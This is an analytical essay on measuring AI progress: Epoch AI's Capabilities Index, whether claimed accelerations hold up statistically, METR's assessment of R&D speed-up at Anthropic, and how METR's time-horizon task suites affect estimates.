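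Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 now have no uncertainty interval because Epoch AI uses their scores to define the scale. Uncertainty about the true distance between them affects other models' scores and growth rates. If the fit overstated that distance by 5%, a model listed at 172 should be at about 174, and every growth rate in points per year would be 5% too low.

The revision also makes scores harder to compare over time. GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026, and on 11 November *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The eight-point rise equals about seven months of progress at the earlier rate, but some of it may come from the change of method between the two dates. A fair comparison requires both scores to come from the same version of the index.

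The S-curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability. Epoch AI therefore records 100% as 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this cutoff affects the results. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a typical error of 10 percentage points for AI models that should score 50%, the formulas imply that an AI model with a perfect score, judged on that benchmark alone, would most likely be 44 points above the benchmark's difficulty. With a cutoff of 99%, the figure would be 36, and with 99.99% it would be 49. An AI model's other scores reduce the effect, but the data can't be used to determine which cutoff is right.

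### One score or four

Rating AI models with a single number means assuming that a model that is better at one kind of task is generally better at the others. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken. The researchers also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that general capability and a second factor explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. He named the second factor "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

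The problem is worse when people are placed on the same scale as AI models. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, so one number cannot describe both. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI therefore refitted the index with four scores for each AI model and for each of several groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. They labelled the four skills fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. The new version predicted held-out benchmark scores much better than a single-score version.

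With the extra scores included, only 6% of the grid had data, and repeated runs settled on different sets of skills. To get the runs to agree, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a family of AI models usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places while fitting the data equally well.

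That disagreement changes the forecasts. In the majority of runs, the best AI models have already passed the average person on fluid intelligence and reach expert level in spring 2027. In the other four runs, they are still below the average person. On agentic tasks, the majority forecast is that AI models will overtake committees of experts by mid-2027, while the minority forecast is that they will pass every human group soon after August 2026. The 95% intervals for some of these dates are years wide. The older question-answering benchmarks don't support a forecast, because nobody has run the most relevant ones on AI models released since mid-2024.

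Epoch AI argues that a single score is justified because benchmarks mostly rank AI models similarly. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the same models was 0.73, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories. The single score also predicts a different kind of measure, METR's time horizons. In Ho and colleagues' data, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

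The benchmarks agree partly because the AI models they test were released years apart. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to correlate more strongly for this reason. Among models released close together, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the ranking can depend on the subject being tested. A single score is therefore more useful for tracking the field over several years than for identifying the current leader.

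### Whether every point is the same size

Rank correlations depend only on the order of AI models, but a growth rate also depends on the distances between them. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* disputes this by analogy with IQ. It argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on both scales, and that going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

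The objection is mathematically sound. Suppose Epoch AI replaced every capability $C$ with $2^{C/5}$ and redrew each benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores and the ranking would stay the same, but a steady gain of 14 points a year would become sevenfold growth a year. The ECI looks linear because Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark has an S-curve of the same basic shape, and that shape does not clearly fit the data better than the alternatives. Ho and colleagues' cut-off straight line fitted just as well, though they do not report a growth rate for it.

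Under any reasonable curve, GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4 and the frontier has kept rising. The choice of curve matters more for claims that the frontier has risen at a constant rate or accelerated, because those depend on the size of each increase.

Removing some benchmarks from a capability scale can change the distances between AI models while barely changing their ranking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a scale similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index from benchmark scores and uses it to adjust the price of AI services for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, where AI models may have seen the answers in training. The ranking of models was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but the rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original decline.

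## Claims that progress on the index has accelerated

Epoch AI has reported that the best score on the ECI began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR has reported a similar speed-up at one company, Anthropic, since October 2025. If both applied to the whole field, AI would now be improving nearly four times as fast as in 2023. The evidence supports a smaller change, and how big each speed-up looks depends largely on a few AI models.

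### Searching for a breakpoint

A trend with one breakpoint consists of two straight lines that meet:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

Here $y$ is the leading AI model's score at time $t$, and $\tau$ is the date of the break. The score rises by $b$ points a year before the break, when the last term is zero, and by $b + c$ points a year afterwards. Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, fitted $a$, $b$ and $c$ by least squares for each, and kept the date with the smallest squared error.

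Searching many dates is more likely to turn up a break by chance than testing one date chosen in advance. Random scatter always makes the trend appear to bend a little somewhere, and the search picks the date where it bends most. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time at any single date, testing three independent dates gives at least one false alarm 14% of the time. Epoch AI's 5,000 dates are far from independent, because moving the break by a day hardly changes the fit, but searching them still makes a false alarm more likely than testing a single date.

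Epoch AI searched for the date when the trend changed and found 8 April 2024. The leading score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. Allowing the slope to change on that date reduced the squared error by about 40% compared with a single straight line. If Epoch AI had chosen the date in advance, an improvement that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The true probability is higher because Epoch AI chose the date by searching the data.

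Epoch AI partly allowed for the search for a break date by counting the date as an extra parameter in its BIC comparison. The bend still had the better BIC, by a factor of 5.7, which would raise a reader's confidence in it from 50% to about 85%. Both figures may be too high, because the usual penalty assumes that every parameter has a true value, and a break date has none if there was no break. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bend had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

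### Six AI models before the break

For this analysis, Epoch AI added back the AI models from before 2023 that the standard ECI leaves out, and accepted some with only three benchmark scores. It found just two usable data points from 2019 and 2020, so it started the dataset in December 2021. The dataset contained 149 AI models, 17 of which set a record on release.

Only six of those record-setting models came before the break, and four of them (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) date from before 2023. Their scores are very uncertain. Megatron-Turing NLG is listed at 110 with an interval of 94 to 127, which includes the 126 that GPT-4 scored over a year later.

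Epoch AI says that its conclusions do not change substantially without the early data. Refitting its published scores from different starting points, with the break held at 8 April 2024, gives these results:

| First AI model in the fit | Record-setters before the break | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 6 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times |
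| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 3 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 times |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 times |

The acceleration still appears when the sparse early data are removed, so those data did not create it. Including them makes it look smaller, because without them the earlier rate depends on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out almost a year apart with nearly the same score. The rate after the break hardly changes, so a forecaster who needs only the recent pace can ignore the early models, but the claim that progress became "almost twice as fast" depends on them.

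### Dividing AI models by how they were trained

In its other comparison, Epoch AI divided similar data by training method instead of date. It fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, starting with GPT-4. The lines rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. For simplicity, Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, along with seven earlier ones.

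These two lines do not have to meet. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. This jump may explain why the breakpoint search placed the break five months before any reasoning model came out, with a 90% interval that ended a few weeks before the first release. The search fitted two lines that had to meet, and such lines can only approximate a jump if the slope changes before it.

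The rate for non-reasoning models also depends heavily on GPT-4. Without it, the other nine improved by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and the reasoning models' advantage falls from 2.2 times to 1.3 times. GPT-4 was far ahead of its time, so its effect on the estimate is a poor reason to exclude it. But the higher rate without it means that non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in 2024, and that reasoning probably accounts for only part of the change in slope.

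Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for the two kinds of AI model, and several curves that steepen gradually. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the following months, then added one observation and repeated the process. It did this for four measures of capability and prepared each dataset in four ways. One version counted only the numbered releases of three large developers. Another filled in the days between records so that a period with many releases would not look like faster progress.

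Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several of the gradually steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Separate lines imply a steady pace from now on, while a steepening curve implies continued acceleration.

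### How soon a doubling of pace would show

Ho and colleagues conclude that their version of the index can detect rapid accelerations, such as one caused by AI automating AI research. A calculation with invented future scores suggests how quickly it could do so. Record scores scatter around Epoch AI's reasoning trend by about 1.2 points, and a new record has arrived every 53 days on average. If the pace now doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the next record would be an unremarkable 2 points above the old trend. The one after that would be 4 points above it, well outside the usual scatter.

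Someone watching for a change from a known date could therefore notice it after about three and a half months. But a single jump of 3 points would produce nearly the same two scores. Distinguishing a jump from a lasting change in slope would take about four records, or seven months, and longer if the date of the change were unknown.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By this standard, if the pace had doubled in October 2025, the change should have been clear by the following autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* looked for such a doubling at a single developer. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

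METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party reference page, the AECI covers about 300 AI models, and Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting a line in two pieces. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

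Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. News coverage left out much of this nuance. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, although METR's baseline is an average over 19 months.

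The statistical interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. When METR varied its choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including AI models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its AI models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

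The interval should also be wider if someone picked October 2025 because the scores appeared to bend there, since that choice has the same weakness as a breakpoint search.

### Which Anthropic models enter the fit

METR's data included AI models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest of these raised the estimate from the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published earlier to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out an argument one could make from the public models alone, that there was a single step up with Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of AI models, and no other change of pace.

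Epoch AI's public scores show how much the largest models affect estimates of acceleration. Anthropic's best public score rose 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to October 2025, then 18 points a year until June 2026, or 1.4 times as fast. The later period contains only five records, and without the last one, Claude Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.2.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph with different groups of AI models. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the data quite well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the figure to 1.69. Both versions include an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's.

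The line for Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models rises faster than METR's, at 35 AECI points a year compared with about 29. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the rates cannot last. dprkay suspects that Anthropic trained the recent Opus models partly on Mythos's outputs, which would let them catch up temporarily. Some of the data points are also not fully independent. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying model.

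A large increase in model size could explain a jump in scores. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay on the early-2026 scores, notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. Anthropic could not keep increasing size at that rate, so gains from this source would soon slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. However, dprkay notes that METR may mean only that compute did not start doubling faster, which would not rule out a one-off jump in compute.

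### What the redactions hide

Outsiders can draw their own trend lines through the scores on METR's graph but can check little else. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny says the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

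These omissions affect the explanation of the speed-up more than the estimate of its size. METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of algorithmic progress would help readers assess this guess. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. An Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured one non-AI factor, whose name is redacted.

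Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

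Anthropic left details of its estimate out of the public version of an earlier report. In August 2026, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D.

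### Training aimed at what benchmarks measure

AI models can score better on an index because developers train them on the kinds of task it contains. Such gains can be real but provide little evidence about other abilities. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI model for correct results, is therefore well suited to these fields, and developers have explicitly targeted them. The measures also overlap, since the ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath.

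The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives AI models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. One would expect this result if progress had accelerated only in the skills developers trained for. The evidence is weak, though, because the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real break could easily go unnoticed.

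Outsiders cannot run the same comparison for Anthropic because most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. dprkay suggests that the index may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest AI models. The shape of the trend would then partly reflect how quickly benchmark designers keep up.

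### One speed-up for each developer

The two reported accelerations may be the same change happening at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break in the overall frontier came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but had one of similar size in late 2025. Each company's pace of progress roughly doubled once. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which benefited Anthropic later than OpenAI.

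Epoch AI's scores fit the first part of this account. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points from March 2023 to August 2024, then by almost 14 in the next four months. Anthropic's best score rose at a steady 12 points a year between February and October 2024.

The explanation for Anthropic's break is harder to test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classes as a reasoning model, came out in February 2025, eight months before the date METR uses for the break. Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training only later. METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Both causes could therefore have contributed at different times. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace could keep rising as the assistants improve, whereas a switch to a better training method would raise it once.

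The frontier as a whole showed no second acceleration up to September 2026. A line fitted to the six record-setting reasoning models released before October 2025 rises 14 points a year and predicts a leading score of 165.9 for mid-September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page showed GPT-6 Astra leading then with 166. If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, the leading score would have been about 13 points higher. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI, so it could improve faster for a year without pushing the leading score above the earlier trend.

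Anthropic has since taken the lead, so any further acceleration by the company should now show up in the overall record. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June, gives a score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that interval, though the Bayesian revision may account for part of the six-point difference from the trend.

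## Time horizons: which tasks are in the suite

Growth in METR's time horizons has sped up along with growth in the ECI, but the horizons are based on far fewer test items. The first suite had 170 tasks, about half the number of problems in the corrected FrontierMath, which is only one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks. METR enlarged the suite in early 2026 and again in November because it had few tasks left that the best AI models could not do. A new set of tasks can change an AI model's horizon even when the model stays the same, so part of any change in the trend may come from the tasks.

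### Where the tasks come from

METR's first suite, TH1, combined three collections. Kwa and colleagues took 97 tasks from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and seven from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research problems each take an expert about eight hours. The shortest HCAST tasks take people about a minute, which is too long to measure differences between early language models, so METR wrote 66 single-step questions, called software atomic actions (SWAA), that take between 1 and 30 seconds.

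| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

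METR includes a task in the suite only if a computer can score the result, the instructions are enough for an outsider to do the work, and at least one person has succeeded at it. METR also wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

These conditions favour self-contained tasks, and METR acknowledged in its January note that all its tasks are of this kind and that none includes a back-and-forth with a person. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues. We therefore cannot tell from the suite whether an AI model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

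Kwa and colleagues tried to avoid one common bias. Some benchmarks keep only the questions that the best AI models of the day get wrong, which makes those models look weak and exaggerates the progress of their successors. HCAST's designers aimed for realistic tasks rather than the hardest possible ones, and METR wrote all the SWAA questions before seeing any AI model attempt them.

The SWAA questions mainly affect the early years of the trend. GPT-2's two-second horizon depends on them almost entirely, because every other task is at least 30 times that long. When Kwa and colleagues left them out, they could measure growth only from 2023, and the rate was within 11% of the 2019 to 2025 rate. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR found that dropping them from the second suite changed horizons by less than 10%. The seven-month doubling time doesn't seem to be an artefact of combining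 one-step questions with real projects.

Other subsets of TH1 gave similar but noisier trends. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that announced the results, lists checks on each of the three collections and on tasks filtered by length. Kwa and colleagues also rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes during the task. AI models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. These checks were designed to detect large differences in trend, so they could have missed a moderately slower pace on messy work.

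### What changed in the second suite

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less. By early 2026, the best AI models' time horizons were approaching that length. The essay *METR Time Horizons* explains that the second suite, TH1.1, has more long tasks and that METR also removed some flawed tasks.

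| Collection | Human time | Tasks in TH1 | Tasks in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to about 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | about 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

Changing the task suite substantially changed the estimated time horizons of some older AI models. METR estimated the horizon of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 5 minutes on TH1 and 4 minutes on TH1.1. Its estimate for the November 2023 version fell from 9 minutes to 4. GPT-4's estimated horizon therefore nearly doubled in eight months on TH1 but showed no measurable improvement on TH1.1.

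Lower readings for old AI models make later progress look faster. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1. Starting from the November 2023 version's 4 minutes, that is 7.5 doublings in 27 months, or one every 3.6 months. Starting from 9 minutes, it would be 6.3 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. A trend line fitted to many AI models depends less on any one of them, but a revision that lowers several early readings at once would also make it steeper.

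Estimates of horizons of a few minutes may be especially unstable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. When difficulty hardly rises with task length, a small change in the success rate changes the estimated horizon a lot.

Removing flawed tasks is usually a harmless improvement, but it can bias time horizon estimates, depending on how the compiler finds the flaws. People tend to investigate a task when a strong AI model unexpectedly fails it, and they have less reason to check a task that the model passes. A search that works this way removes more failures than successes and raises the time horizons of the newest AI models most. A fair search would check solved and unsolved tasks equally often.

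*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons on TH1.1 have recently grown about 10-fold a year, or doubled every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's old estimate. The new tasks explain only part of that difference, because the seven-month figure is an average since 2019 and the faster one covers only recent AI models. For the years before 2024, the essay estimates growth of about threefold a year, which is close to METR's old estimate.

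### Why readings above 16 hours were unreliable

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. No task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and few are close to that length. To find the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including some that the model usually fails.

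Opus 4.6 shows how little information the longest tasks provide. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Another AI model with a 16-hour horizon and an equally steep curve would still complete 41% of 30-hour tasks, so nothing in the suite would be clearly too hard for it.

Doubling that AI model's horizon from 16 to 32 hours would raise its expected success rate on eight-hour tasks from 60% to 70%, or from 12 to 14 successes in a sample of 20. A scoring bug or a topic that happens to suit the model could easily change the results of two tasks, which would make the estimated horizon wrong by a factor of two.

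The uncertainty was already large before METR added the notice. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Cotra attributes the width of the interval to the suite being nearly saturated.

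Running each task more often would add little precision, because AI models tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of succeeding at each mixed task, running every task eight times instead of once reduces the standard error of its overall success rate by only 16%, while using eight times as many tasks would reduce it by 65%.

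Adding more tasks of that length is expensive, however. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. The human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used for the first suite took 2,529 hours in total.

### Taking out the public tasks

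METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, deliberately or by accident. In TH1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks are public, along with their solutions. These are one SWAA question, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. An analyst worried about contamination could reasonably exclude these tasks. When METR did, most AI models' horizons moved by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

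Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5, the previous version, always succeeded at one of the five RE-Bench tasks and had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on the other four. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on three of those four and 86% on the other.

Five tasks can have so much influence partly because METR gives less weight to tasks from large families. The five RE-Bench tasks appear to be in separate families, so together they would outweigh a family of 20 similar tasks. They are also among the longest tasks in the suite, with lengths close to Opus 4.6's horizon.

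Contamination is possible but seems unlikely. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. RE-Bench tasks reward repeatedly improving something's speed or accuracy, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work in general. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

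Leaving out the public tasks also removes all of RE-Bench, so an AI model that is good at optimization scores lower whether or not it has seen the answers. Testing on private optimization tasks of similar length would separate the effect of optimization skill from the effect of having seen the answers. If Opus 4.6 did as well on those tasks as on RE-Bench, the longer horizon would be the fairer estimate for work that includes optimization.

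The choice of tasks greatly affects how fast Anthropic seems to have improved. Cotra gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and says that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. The implied doubling time is two months with all tasks and 4.8 months with only private tasks, assuming that Opus 4.5 stayed at five hours. Changing Opus 4.5's horizon by up to 10% in either direction would put the private-task figure anywhere from 3.7 to 6.5 months, so a comparison of two consecutive releases is weak evidence of the pace of progress.

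A longer trend is much less sensitive. Suppose ten AI models are released at regular intervals over two years, with horizons doubling every four months. If the last model's horizon falls as much as Opus 4.6's did and the others don't change, the fitted doubling time rises to about 4.3 months. This fits METR's general experience with TH1.1, in which the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty about a single AI model's horizon than the choice of formula does. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

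### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

For much of 2025, the leading AI models had horizons of between one and four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot*, a widely discussed LessWrong essay, argues that this is too few to justify the attention the chart was getting. Only six of the tasks took between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests.

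Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks. According to the essay, this probably had more to do with the topic than the length, because developers in early 2025 were cautious about teaching AI models skills that attackers could use. The sample is too small to settle the matter, since a model that could do a third of all tasks of that length would still fail all of six randomly chosen ones about 9% of the time.

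The essay also describes an easy way for a developer to lengthen its AI models' time horizons. HCAST's documentation describes its tasks by topic, so a developer could see that cybersecurity contests were common near the frontier and train on similar ones without access to the private tasks. A developer could even do this unintentionally, by deciding that cybersecurity was a valuable skill.

A rough calculation supports the worry about sample size. If only the 14 tasks counted, solving eight of them instead of seven would lengthen the horizon by about 60% on a curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.6. The real effect is smaller because METR fits the curve to tasks of every length, and results on the shorter and longer tasks limit how far it can shift. For the same reason, the horizon depends on the curve's shape as well as on results near the frontier.

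METR accepts much of the criticism about coverage. In its March note, it calls the task distribution the most important source of uncertainty in its results. The suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so METR says the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence. It argues that its published intervals already include this uncertainty.

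That defence addresses the possibility that the tasks were an unlucky draw, but it only partly addresses the essay's objection. The intervals come from resampling the same suite, so if cybersecurity contests dominate the two-to-four-hour range, they also dominate it in most of the resampled suites. The intervals therefore give little indication of how the results would change with a different mixture of tasks, or after developers had trained models for this one.

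The objection is also stronger for individual AI models than for the long-run trend. An odd set of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range would distort the estimated time horizons of models that fall in that range. The frontier moved through it within months, so the resulting bump or dip would affect a line fitted to 2025 alone far more than one fitted to six years of data.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

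METR's third suite, TH2, followed on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public AI models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

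The doubling time matches the one implied by *METR Time Horizons* at the start of the year and is close to the three and a half months that Kwa gave in January. This suggests that the fast pace is not a quirk of TH1.1. Three separate datasets would provide stronger confirmation, because METR added tasks to an existing suite and the periods overlap. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute, but it had not slowed by November.

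The endpoints give a slightly slower rate than the fit, which has a doubling time of 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The difference would be smaller if the 27-hour AI model had an earlier release date. It could also arise if the March 2025 record was above the general trend, since a fitted line does not have to pass through its first and last points.

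Comparing an old horizon estimate with a new one also mixes results from different task suites. Suppose the new tasks are a little easier for their length than the old ones, which makes every AI model's measured horizon 1.5 times as long. If the one-hour estimate comes from the old suite and the 27-hour estimate from the new one, the change of tasks accounts for 0.6 of the 4.8 doublings, and the true doubling time is 4.8 months instead of 4.2. To avoid this, researchers can run a good number of older AI models on the new tasks and fit the trend only to results from those tasks.

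Cotra's forecasts give some idea of how a noisy reading can mislead. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the software forecasts were already much too conservative. The top reading in November was 27 hours, not far above the January median. That reading came from different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast held up better than Cotra expected in March.

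Each suite becomes outdated quickly. If METR extended the range of reliable measurement tenfold, from 16 hours to 160, the best AI models would exceed it in a year at the current pace. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of that length would take 16,000 hours. Instead of timing people, METR could estimate how long they need or use tasks whose results it can compare without human times, but either would change what the horizon measures.

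TH2 also includes open-ended tasks, on which AI models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who graded the tests considered none of them useful. In the other, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

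These results limit what forecasters can conclude from the 27-hour figure. Designing an evaluation is part of AI research, and it is hard to train for because nobody can check the answer automatically. Kinniment and colleagues find that AI models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But forecasting when AI could take over research requires trends for both hard-to-score and automatically checkable tasks, and only the checkable ones currently have a long record.

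### Other kinds of work

METR has also calculated horizons from benchmarks in other fields. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If an AI model's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon on software, and both double every 3.6 months, that field is two years behind software. If the horizon in that field doubles every seven months instead, it will take almost four years to reach today's level on software, and the gap will keep widening.

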